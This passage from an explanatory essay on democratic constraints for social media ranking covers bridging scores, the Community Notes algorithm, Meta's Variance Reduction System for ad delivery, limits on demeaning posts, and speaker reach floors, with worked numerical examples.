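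Another problem is that the codebook treats emotion as a sign of animosity, so an angry but accurate account of police abuse may score badly. Jia and colleagues accept that anger can be the right response to injustice, and suggest balancing several values instead of relying on one. The same method can score posts for many other values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, each user's survey answers set the weight of each value, so users choose the values instead of the platform. This leaves a gap in the protection for democracy, because people who enjoy partisan attacks can keep them in their feeds.

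### Rewarding approval from both camps

A score can also be based on readers' reactions rather than a judgement of the text. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) propose ranking that increases understanding and trust between people on opposite sides of a divide. They find diverse approval the most promising signal, meaning that people who normally disagree respond well to the same item. They suggest that praise from unexpected sources makes people reconsider, and that posts which receive such praise tend to be accurate and in good faith.

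Suppose that a country has two political camps of equal size. Post X attacks one of them, and post Y explains a disputed policy. A simple bridging score multiplies the approval rates of the two camps:

| Post | Approval in camp 1 | Approval in camp 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Y | 48% | 46% | 47% | 0.22 |
| Z | 95% | 25% | 60% | 0.24 |

X has the higher average, but Y's product is more than twice X's. If camp 1 made up 80% of users, the average for X would rise to 74%, while the products would stay the same. Under ranking by product, a large camp therefore can't push a post to the top merely by outnumbering the other.

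The ranking depends on the formula. Post Z has a slightly higher product than Y, although only a quarter of camp 2 approves of Z. A stricter rule that used only the lower of the two approval rates would put Y first, with 46% against 25%. In a feed, the developer would multiply the bridging score by a weight and add the result to predicted engagement, whereas a penalty would be subtracted.

To use either rule, a platform has to identify which users usually disagree with each other. It could ask users which party they support, or infer this from their behaviour. Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan has used for digital policy, sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote on each other's comments. YourView, an Australian site that ran before the 2013 election, gave commenters more credibility when people on the other side of an issue supported what they wrote. Such methods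 rely on patterns of votes, so they can work in many languages, whereas a codebook for American party politics would need rewriting for each country.

Scoring a post for approval across political divides requires votes from both sides. If the post has circulated on only one side, a developer has to predict the other side's reactions. One of the rankers in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a language model to judge whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, but nobody systematically checked those judgements.

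### How Community Notes decides what to show

The best-documented use of bridging is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Twitter's Birdwatch. Users write short notes that correct a misleading post or add context, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, Twitter showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were favourable. That rule let a large or well-organised camp get its own notes shown, and in February 2022 Twitter replaced it with a bridging algorithm.

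The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who developed it at Twitter, model the rating that user u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The terms have the following meanings:

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- iᵤ is the leniency of this particular rater.
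- fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- iₙ is the helpfulness that remains once the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The system searches for the numbers that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, without labels for who is on the left or the right. People who rate the same notes in the same way end up close together on the scale. This technique, called matrix factorisation, is common in recommender systems, where a high value of fᵤ × fₙ is a reason to show an item to a user. In Community Notes, the term accounts for partisan approval, which keeps that approval out of the note's score.

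Suppose that every rater has a baseline (μ + iᵤ) of 0.3, with left-leaning raters at −1 on the viewpoint scale and right-leaning raters at +1. A note criticises a right-wing politician. All 90 left-leaning raters call it helpful, and all 10 right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. Since 90% of its ratings are favourable, the old rule would have shown it. In the model, iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = −0.5 reproduce the ratings exactly:

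left: 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1

right: 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0

So the note's score is only 0.2. Another note, which 80% of each camp rates as helpful and the rest rate as unhelpful, would have failed the old rule. Its score is 0.5, with fₙ = 0.

If only left-leaning raters had responded to the first note, their ratings could not have shown whether it was helpful or merely agreeable to the left, because any helpfulness and viewpoint match that add up to 0.7 would fit. The algorithm chooses between these combinations by penalising large numbers, and the penalty on iₙ² (0.15) is five times the penalty on fₙ² (0.03). The total penalty is smallest when viewpoint accounts for five sixths of the 0.7, which leaves a helpfulness score of about 0.12. A note can therefore hardly get a high score until raters with different viewpoints have approved it.

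*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) explains that X now shows a note if its score is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. The rule is a constraint in the sense that enthusiasm in one camp cannot make up for a score below 0.40. The original system also ignored raters whose judgements differed too often from the provisional outcome. This and a similar check on people who wrote notes removed about half of all raters.

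Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a misleading tweet with a note chosen by an early version of the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw it alone. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. The algorithm's notes rated higher for helpfulness than the baselines, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and about 10 among Republicans. A later survey found a smaller reduction in agreement, of about 26%. In a randomised test on the platform, people who could see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated tweets.

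### Few notes, and late ones

According to Laprevotte, X shows only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted X's open-source algorithm in 2025, shows 6%. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) gives the half-life of reposts on X as about six hours, and earlier studies found that a post had typically received about 80% of its engagement before its note appeared. A note that halved the remaining engagement would therefore reduce the total by only about 10%.

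The formula itself causes part of the delay, because the penalty on iₙ also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. For a note with k ratings,

iₙ = r × k / (k + 9)

where r is the average amount by which its ratings exceed what the raters' leniency and viewpoints predict. The note that 80% of each camp liked has an r of 0.5, so it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had failed only because of this threshold. A third of them would pass if they received more ratings like those they already had. Few will, because more than two thirds of the older notes in this group got no further usable ratings after their third day.

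This caution keeps X from showing notes because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings. Laprevotte proposes relaxing it by showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight counts, as those behind several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have shown 35,945 more. A sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule selected. But when both rules selected a note, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, so a better threshold would do more to increase the number of notes shown than to reduce the delay.

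AI has made notes quicker to write. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), of the Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a single AI system now writes 52% of the notes X shows, although human raters still decide which ones appear. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. The company therefore has a large influence over which posts get a proposed note.

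Elections are a hard test because many false claims appear in a short time and few people are outside the two camps. Shortly before the American midterms, NewsGuard, which rates news sources, found that Community Notes on X had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims the company examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). In the first nationwide American vote that Meta's platforms went through without professional fact-checkers, notes appeared on politicians' posts, but Mantzarlis (2026) observes in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that not all of them were fact checks.

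*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how a displayed note can disappear from a post when new ratings push it back below the threshold. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 36,077 pairs of similar misleading posts, where one had a visible note and the other only a proposed one. The visible notes had no detectable effect on how much misleading material the corrected users posted afterwards.

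### Disagreements the algorithm misses

The model places everyone on one scale, which turns out to run roughly from left to right. But two people who vote for the same party can differ in how far they trust health agencies or official statistics. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, the note has bridged a real disagreement, but the model treats them as like-minded. This simplification did little harm when the system was small. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second scale in 2022 and found that it hardly improved the predictions.

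In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to far more data, 212.9 million ratings, and found that, contrary to the earlier result, a second scale did help to predict ratings the model had not seen. They interpret this scale as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

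This doesn't mean X should have shown the rest. Some may have been less helpful, and a bridging rule with two scales might reject them for dividing people over trust. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open. Their result does show that "approval across the divide" depends on which divide the designers measure, so a rule that bridges left and right may do nothing for people who distrust every official source.

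Small language communities often have too few raters. X shows 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos compared notes with equal numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the rule itself does not seem to disadvantage Greek notes. Greek readers still get fewer corrections, and a uniform rule can't fix that without more raters. A small pool of raters may also be easier to manipulate. Even across the whole system, a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, and simulations that Laprevotte cites suggest that a coordinated group of 5–20% of raters could suppress the notes it targets.

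### Whether approval amounts to understanding

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Clyde (2022) argues that a metric cannot create understanding between citizens. Responding to an earlier paper by Ovadya, he compares bridging with mini-publics, in which a cross-section of citizens discuss an issue for several days with moderators and experts. Participants often become less polarized, but Clyde considers the process democratic because they leave with a considered opinion they can stand behind. With a bridging algorithm, citizens receive posts it has selected without having worked through the disagreement themselves.

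Clyde also fears that the algorithm would reward blandness. If reach depends on approval from both sides, people with an uncomfortable message have a reason to soften it, and he asks whether climate campaigners should play down what they expect to happen. Democracies sometimes need positions that most people consider extreme. He adds that basic rights are not quantities to maximise, so they don't fit into a score where gains elsewhere can offset a loss.

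Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging aims to make conflict better, not to end it or move everyone to the centre. A post can win approval across divides without producing agreement, since readers can value an opponent's argument and still reject it. They regard every formula as an imperfect proxy for understanding, and recommend using several measures and checking them against the original goal. They add that engagement ranking also influences people, and that few platforms examined its risks with the same care before adopting it.

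The reply answers the charge that bridging demands consensus, but it leaves campaigners with an incentive to soften their messages. Suppose that 85% of one camp and 15% of the other value a blunt warning about climate change, while 60% and 40% value a softer version. Average approval is 50% for both. The product of the two rates is 0.13 for the blunt warning and 0.24 for the softer one, so a campaigner who wants to reach more people should choose the softer one. The softening makes for better conflict if it removed an insult and is a loss if it removed a fact, but the approval rates don't show which it removed.

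Ovadya and Thorburn concede that a bridging feed might fill up with cat videos, which nearly everyone likes. If 90% of each camp approved of a video, the product of the two rates would be 0.81, far above that of any of the political posts. A developer can avoid this by comparing political posts only with each other, as the bridging ranker in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* did when it replaced political posts with other political posts. This keeps politics in the feed, but mild political posts can still rank above forceful ones.

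Bertani and colleagues offer some evidence on how people behave under a bridging rule. They compared Community Notes contributors in the eight months before the change of algorithm with those in the seven months after it. A score for how neatly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. This fits the idea of better conflict more than the fear of blandness, although it isn't evidence that contributors understood each other any better. The study had no control group, so other changes at Twitter may also have played a part.

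Clyde's objection has less force against Community Notes than against a bridging feed. A note leaves the post in place and adds information that readers can ignore, whereas a feed that ranks by diverse approval makes divisive posts harder to find. Community Notes is more likely to leave a false claim uncorrected because one camp will not accept any correction. Wojcik and colleagues recognised this risk from the start, noting that in an extreme case the system might select good notes only on trivial topics.

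A post that both camps approve of can still be harmful. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, in which case a post that expresses it could score well. They suggest that bridging may need additional constraints. The AAPA score would be a weak safeguard because most of its variables concern relations between the two parties, and a post can demean an ethnic or religious group without mentioning either party.

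## Equal treatment of readers, speakers and the people posts are about

Democracies owe their citizens equal treatment, and a personalised feed can undermine this. It treats readers unequally when it shows some groups fewer opportunities than others, or different political information. It can harm the people posts are about if viewers who often see a group demeaned come to treat its members worse. It treats speakers unequally when some citizens' political posts have little chance of reaching anyone.

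Equal treatment requires different constraints for readers, for speakers and for the people posts are about. A feed that showed every job advert equally to men and women could still be full of insults about immigrants.

### Unequal opportunities for readers

The clearest evidence about readers comes from advertising, because a researcher can buy an advert and see who receives it. The advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, and the platform's algorithm decides which members of that audience see the advert. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) describes earlier audits which found that Meta's algorithm skewed the delivery of housing and job adverts by race and gender, even when the advertiser had chosen a demographically balanced audience.

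*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) traces this research back to 2013, when Latanya Sweeney found that Google was more likely to show adverts for arrest records with Black names than with white ones. It also explains how a skew can arise without anyone intending it. The platform predicts who will respond to an advert, and its predictions can follow stereotypes. Facebook, for example, delivered bodybuilding adverts to an audience that was more than 80% male. Competition between advertisers can also skew delivery. Adverts for science and technology jobs reached more men than women because showing adverts to women cost more. If two groups do respond at different rates, even perfectly accurate predictions will produce a skew, so equal delivery will reduce clicks.

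In *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought political adverts on Facebook and found that the platform showed them more to users whose politics seemed to match the advert, and charged more to reach other users. A campaign trying to reach its opponents' supporters may therefore fail, and those voters won't know that they missed its adverts.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

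The best-known constraint of this kind in commercial use is Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings the makeup of the audience that sees an advert closer to that of the audience that could have seen it. The US government sued Meta in June 2022 over discrimination in housing adverts. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054 and change how it delivers such adverts. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required the VRS as part of that change. Writing as Meta's vice president of civil rights, Austin (2023) reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the company launched the system for American housing adverts in January 2023 and extended it to job and credit adverts that October.

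The system counts impressions, meaning each time an advert appears on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of | eligible share − delivered share |

Suppose women make up 55% of the eligible audience but receive 70% of an advert's impressions. The difference is 15 percentage points for each group, so the variance is 15%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

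To calculate the eligible share, Meta weights each person by the number of adverts they saw in the previous 30 days. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women see twice as many adverts, the target is two thirds women. The rule therefore carries over existing differences in how much each group uses the platform.

To change who sees an advert, the VRS alters the advertiser's bid. Adverts compete for each place on the screen in an auction, and the one with the highest total value wins:

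total value = bid × predicted chance of the desired action + quality score

An advert with a bid of 2, a predicted chance of 0.03 and a quality score of 0.01 is worth 0.07 (2 × 0.03 + 0.01) and loses to a rival worth 0.08. If Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) multiplies the bid by 1.25, the value rises to 0.085 and the advert wins. The system measures the variance repeatedly while the advert runs, and a machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer. Meta thus enforces a ceiling on the variance by adjusting the bid, much as an engineer might raise λ until harm falls to the permitted level.

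Only a set proportion of adverts has to meet the ceiling. The table gives the targets for housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions and the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse is the outside reviewer that Meta proposed and pays, with the government's consent.

| Measure | Ceiling on variance | Adverts that had to meet it | Adverts that met it, May–August 2024 |
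|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

When the two sides agreed on these targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system as before. In a June 2026 paper, Corpus and Koenecke describe it as in use. Using it for job and credit adverts was voluntary from the start.

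### What the system achieved

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by buying 36 pairs of adverts. The two adverts in a pair were identical, except that the researchers declared one a housing advert, which switches the system on. They used adverts for things like golf, hair products and colleges, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing adverts. Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex was mostly below 5% even without the VRS.

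This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience. They estimated those figures from the average delivery of the same adverts under the VRS, so the adverts were likely to come out close to the estimate. The test shows that the VRS moves very different adverts towards the same mix of viewers, but it can't show that this mix matches the eligible audience.

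Adverts under the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six tests with the hair product advert, both of the groups being compared saw less of it. Lawyers call this levelling down, because it achieves equality by taking something from one group without giving it to the other. Job and credit adverts showed less improvement than housing adverts. Black users received 60–65% of the hair advert's impressions without the VRS, 43–44% when the researchers declared it a housing advert, and 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit advert.

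Some of these problems come from the targets. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that if 100 men each see an advert once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero. A rule that counted people instead of impressions would catch this. The targets also give a small advert the same weight as a huge one. Imana and colleagues calculated the possible effect using public data on about 33,000 political adverts. If the 19% of adverts that may exceed the 10% ceiling for race were the largest ones, 79% of all impressions would fall outside the limit. They have no evidence that Meta has used this freedom.

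Imana and colleagues split an advert's budget into separate campaigns for each demographic group, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). American advertisers can't do this themselves for housing, jobs or credit, because platforms don't let them target those adverts by demographic group, but a platform could do it for them.

Neither method covers every kind of opportunity. The VRS, for example, does not apply to education adverts. In February 2025 a civil rights group sued Meta, alleging that it steered for-profit college adverts to Black users and public college adverts to white users, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

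In politics, a similar rule would best suit information that every citizen has an equal claim to, such as how to register to vote. It would need to cover more than race and sex. Corpus and Koenecke mention a California campaign for a food benefit that consistently reached too few Spanish speakers, a group the VRS doesn't measure. The rule would suit partisan posts less well, because people who follow politics closely have good reason to want more of them than others do.

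### How demeaning posts may affect their targets

A post can harm members of a minority who never see it, if it changes how other people treat them. The best causal evidence comes from *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), in which the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. In weeks when more posts about refugees appeared on the Facebook page of the AfD, a far-right party, attacks rose more in towns where more people were active on that page.

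This pattern alone doesn't prove that Facebook contributed to the attacks, because a crime in the news might both lead to more posts and anger people in those towns. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at major Facebook outages and local internet outages, whose timing has nothing to do with refugees. During the outages, the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared in the towns where it had been strongest, which is hard to explain if the news alone was responsible.

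The study's findings still fall well short of supporting a rule on ranking. An outage shuts down groups, event pages and comments as well as the feed, so the study can't rule out that attackers used Facebook to find each other. The data cover towns, not individuals, so nobody knows what the attackers had seen. Attacks are also rare and extreme, which makes them weak evidence of whether an employer or landlord treats refugees worse after months of hostile posts. Müller and Schwarz conclude that social media can help spread hatred, but they do not conclude that it creates hatred.

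Other studies support parts of the account. In *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the spread of the Russian network VK increased hate crime in cities where nationalists already had strong support, but not elsewhere. In an experiment by Wiktor Soral and colleagues, reported in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (2018), people who read hateful comments became less sensitive to such language and more prejudiced against its targets. This is directly relevant to repeated exposure, although the researchers measured attitudes, not behaviour.

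There is also some evidence that a limit can help. From 2018, platforms in Germany faced fines for failing to remove illegal hate speech. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2022), by Rafael Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, found that attacks on refugees then fell slightly more in towns with more far-right Facebook users. The law dealt with removal, so the effect of moving such posts lower in a feed remains untested.

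### Limits on the average and limits for each user

A limit on the average share of hostile posts across a platform is a poor safeguard if those posts do most damage among people who see many of them. Suppose that hostile posts about minorities make up half of what 4 in every 100 users see, and that the other 96 see none. The average is 2%, so the platform would meet a 2% limit. A system that maximises engagement would tend to produce this pattern, because engagement rises most when all the permitted hostile posts go to the people who respond to them. According to the Russian and German studies, violence is also most likely to follow in places with many such people.

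A limit for each user prevents this. If hostile posts could fill no more than 5% of anyone's feed, the four users would see a tenth as many as before, and the average would fall to 0.2%. Celis and colleagues' limits work this way because they apply to every type of user.

However, a limit for each user allows more hostile posts in total. All 100 users could reach 5%, which would raise the average from 2% to 5%. The targeted group would then meet fewer people who had seen a lot of abuse, but many more who had seen some. A developer who wants to prevent both outcomes needs both limits. With a 2% limit on the average and a 5% limit for each user, no more than 40 of the 100 users could reach 5%.

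A percentage limit on hostile posts lets heavy users see more of them than light users do. At 5%, someone who sees 100 posts a day can see up to 5 hostile ones, while someone who sees 1,000 can see up to 50. If repetition causes the harm, the limit should be a number of posts per week. A single limit covering hostility towards all groups also gives little protection to a small minority if all the permitted posts are about its members.

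### The claim that speakers should be heard

Anyone with an account can post about politics, but few will be widely heard. Brown (2026), in *Democracy Needs Reach*, argues that this violates political equality. He starts from the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that citizens should have an equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Equal votes don't ensure this, because someone with far more money can still have far more influence over how others vote. Brown argues that reach, the number of people who are shown a speaker's post, is the same kind of resource as money.

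Reach is very unevenly distributed. Brown cites a study of Twitter in which the top 20% of users had 96% of all followers and received 93% of retweets. Some of this inequality has little to do with what people say. Ranking tends to give more reach to those who already have it, and users can pay for promotion. In 2023 Elon Musk had engineers change Twitter's algorithm to promote his own posts. Building a following also takes time and skill that not everyone has.

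Brown argues, adapting a standard from John Rawls, that two people with the same talent and the same ambition to be heard should have the same chance of an audience, though he doesn't think everyone should get the same audience. By talent he means whether people would want to listen. A platform can't measure this for someone whose posts hardly anyone has seen, so Brown proposes a principle of charity: platforms should not assume that speakers with little reach deserve no more. Some of these speakers will turn out to have nothing that others want to hear, but Brown considers giving them more reach a smaller mistake than continuing to ignore the rest.

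His proposal is a recommendation floor. In his example, a platform guarantees each verified account 500 impressions for each of up to ten political posts a week. It shows the posts to people likely to be interested, so a post in Japanese about bike lanes in Tokyo goes to Tokyo residents who follow local politics. After that, the post competes as usual. The limit of ten gives people no reason to flood the platform with posts.

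Brown also considers a ceiling on reach but doesn't defend it. A ceiling could stop a video of police brutality from spreading, or make it harder for citizens to follow what their leaders say. He rejects giving extra reach to members of disadvantaged groups, because platforms would have to ask users for sensitive information, people could lie about it, and the practice might be illegal in some countries.

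Libertarians object that platforms are private property, so their owners should be free to ignore a political post, just as a shopping centre may turn away political campaigners. Brown replies that an owner's rights depend on what the space is for. People may choose whom to invite to their living room on any grounds, but a café owner may not refuse customers because of their race, and large platforms are now where much public debate takes place. This reply supports a duty not to discriminate between speakers better than it supports a duty to find each of them an audience, because a café owner has to serve everyone but doesn't have to find company for them.

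Another objection is that readers would have to see posts they didn't choose. Brown answers that readers could scroll past these posts and would still decide whom to follow or block. He adds that they have little control over recommendations now. A further objection is that floors would cost platforms and influencers money, and Brown replies that health warnings cost tobacco companies money too.

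### How many guaranteed posts a feed can hold

The reply about scrolling past depends on how many of these posts there are. Every impression that a speaker gains takes up a place in some reader's feed. If every account used its full 5,000, each reader would on average receive 5,000 such posts a week, or more than 700 a day. If 2% of accounts did, the average would be 100 a week:

guaranteed posts per reader = share of accounts using the floor × size of the floor

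Someone who sees 100 posts a day could perhaps tolerate 100 of these posts a week, a seventh of their feed. But Brown would send them to interested people. If a quarter of users were interested in politics, each of them would receive 400 a week, more than half of a feed that size.

A developer could instead start from the space available and set aside 5% of each user's feed, which is 35 posts out of 700 a week. If 2% of accounts took part, each could be guaranteed 1,750 impressions a week, but if 10% did, the guarantee would fall to 350. Brown would verify that each account belongs to one person, but AI can write ten political posts for that person in seconds, so many more than 2% might take part.

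A modest floor may still be worth having. Going from 20 readers to 350 could matter a great deal to someone campaigning about a local school, even though it does little to reduce the influence of an account with millions of followers. Brown accepts that floors would not make influence equal, and says researchers would need simulations and platform data to choose the numbers.

### Giving each large group a place

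Another way to deal with unequal reach is to guarantee a place to each large group of like-minded people instead of to each speaker. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), Revel, Milli and colleagues, most of them researchers at Meta, apply this idea to comment sections. They worry that ranking comments by civility or by approval from people on different sides can push out legitimate views.

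Justified representation, a condition from the theory of elections, can be applied to choosing which comments to highlight in a discussion. Suppose that n people read the discussion and there is room to highlight k comments. In every group of at least n/k readers who all approve of the same comment, at least one member must approve of at least one highlighted comment.

Suppose there are 100 readers and five places for highlighted comments, so a group needs 20 people to qualify for a place. If 60 readers approve of the same five comments and the other 40 approve only of a sixth, ranking by approval would highlight the first five and none that the 40 approve of. The condition requires the sixth comment to replace one of the five, which lowers total approvals from 300 to 280.

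A developer can check a selection by finding the readers who approve of none of its comments. If at least n/k of them approve of the same missing comment, the selection fails. This condition is weak. If 21 of the 40 had also liked one of the highlighted comments, the other 19 would be too few for the condition to guarantee them a comment they approve of.

The condition works with any method of scoring comments. It is a constraint rather than a penalty, because the system picks the highest-scoring selection that meets it. In the worst case, this can greatly reduce the total score, because the only comment that represents a group may score very low. The loss is much smaller when readers fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members like, because one place per group is then enough and the system can fill the rest by score. With two groups and eight places, the selection keeps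 at least three quarters of the highest possible score.

Revel and colleagues tested this on discussions about campus protests on Remesh, a service that organisations use to gather opinions. Two sessions with about 300 participants each produced ten questions with comments to rank. For each question, the researchers chose eight comments, with and without the condition. They used three scores: total approval, the lowest approval rate among left, centre and right, and a text classifier's rating for qualities such as respect and reasoning.

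| Score | Readers with no comment they approve of, without the condition | With the condition | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approval | 18% | 5% | About 5% |
| Approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | About 6% |
| Text classifier | 4% | 2% | About 15% |

Ranking by approval across political camps left out almost as many people as ranking by total approval, and it broke the condition on half the questions. This supports the worry that bridging can favour comments from the middle at the expense of everyone else. The text classifier's selections met the condition on all ten questions before the researchers applied their algorithm. The 15% loss therefore came from the algorithm, which uses a shortcut because finding the best selection can take too long. A developer could avoid the loss by first checking whether the original selection meets the condition.

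Each participant had voted on only a few comments and Remesh's software predicted the rest, so the results depend on guesses about what people think. On a social media platform, approval would have to be inferred from likes, which may not reflect what people value. Revel and colleagues also only re-ranked old comments, so they don't know how users would react to the new ranking.

Representative ranking doesn't guarantee any individual speaker a place. A group's place could go to a comment by a celebrity every time. Small minorities aren't guaranteed a place either, since with eight places a group needs an eighth of all readers to be sure of one. Brown's floors would help a lone speaker who gets no place under this method, but they would also show readers many more posts they may not want.

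### Equal treatment of persons and of viewpoints

The constraints that protect speakers can conflict with those that protect the people posts are about. Suppose an eighth of the readers of a discussion approve only of a comment that calls a religious minority vermin. If there are eight places for highlighted comments, representative ranking would have to give one to that comment. A recommendation floor would also guarantee an audience to anyone who posted it. A limit on demeaning posts would reduce the comment's reach, but would most restrict people whose politics rest on the idea that some citizens are worth less than others.

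Brown avoids part of the conflict by applying floors only to posts that follow the platform's moderation rules, but this leaves the decision to whoever writes the rules. He also cites Ronald Dworkin, who held that society should give people without money or influence a real chance to be heard, without censoring anyone, including racists.

One argument for putting persons first is that citizens' claim to be heard rests on their being equals, so that claim can't entitle them to an audience for denying that others are equals. Deciding which posts do that is difficult. A statement that immigrants commit more crime may be a sincere reading of statistics, a smear, or both. A developer can reduce the problem by judging how a post describes people rather than which policy it supports. A post that argues for less immigration would then pass, while one that calls immigrants vermin would count towards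 the limit. Prejudice expressed politely would still get through, and the limit could still affect one party's supporters more than another's.

Classifier errors can also cause the rule to harm the people it should protect. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that civility classifiers disproportionately flag comments in African-American English and comments about experiences of racism. A limit that relied on such a classifier to shield Black speakers from abuse could reduce their reach.

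### Checking for bias without recording who people are

To find such a mistake, somebody has to know which speakers are Black. Most platforms don't ask, and many users would not want them to know. Meta's ad system deals with this by estimating race from a person's surname and area, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

probability of a group, given surname and area ∝ (share of people with the surname who belong to the group) × (share of the group who live in the area)

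Suppose 40% of people with a person's surname are Black and 60% are white, and the share of all Black Americans who live in that person's area is twice the share of all white Americans who do. The odds that the person is Black rather than white are then 0.4 × 2 to 0.6 × 1, a probability of 57%. Meta uses a threshold of 50%, so it would count the person as Black, with a 43% chance of being wrong. Such errors may average out across a large audience, but they make the method unsuitable for deciding how to treat an individual.

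Meta doesn't store these estimates, and it adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out a person's race from them. This protects users but makes the system harder to check. Guidehouse received only totals for each advert, so it had to invent a dataset to test the method. In that dataset, the results changed with the probability threshold. Imana and colleagues could measure race independently only because North Carolina's public voter records include it.

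Meta also keeps race and sex out of the model that adjusts bids. The model receives a numerical summary of each viewer and the latest measurement of variance. But *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system works, the effect is the same as using race and sex directly. The treatment is therefore not blind to race, though leaving these characteristics out of the model may reassure users or satisfy lawyers.

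Checks for equal treatment can leave out people who have no label. The VRS ignores users of unknown gender when it calculates variance by sex. Corpus and Koenecke faced the same problem when they helped an American state agency advertise resources for small businesses on Google. Google labelled users as male, female or unknown, and its system showed the adverts to too many men. Splitting the budget between men and women to remedy this would have excluded the unknown users, who are more likely to be poor or non-binary. A version that included them reduced the skew and cost less than targeting by gender alone.

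A constraint on political posts would use labels that include party, religion and ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Some constraints don't need these labels. A limit on how many demeaning posts each user sees requires information only about the posts. Representative ranking identifies groups by what people approve of, so it can detect divisions that nobody thought to label. But it needs a record of those approvals, which can reveal a person's politics as clearly as a label would. It would also miss discrimination against a group whose members disagree with each other.

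A platform could instead ask volunteers for their details and use that information only for audits. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, it could estimate the difference in the share who saw a voter registration notice to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a skew as large as those the VRS was built to correct, though volunteers may differ from people who decline.

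## The case for leaving political aims out of ranking

The constraints described so far all require somebody to choose a political aim for a feed. Some critics think nobody should make this choice for other people. Few of them defend engagement ranking, and many want to replace it with feeds that have no political aim or that users choose for themselves.

### Influence that readers cannot see

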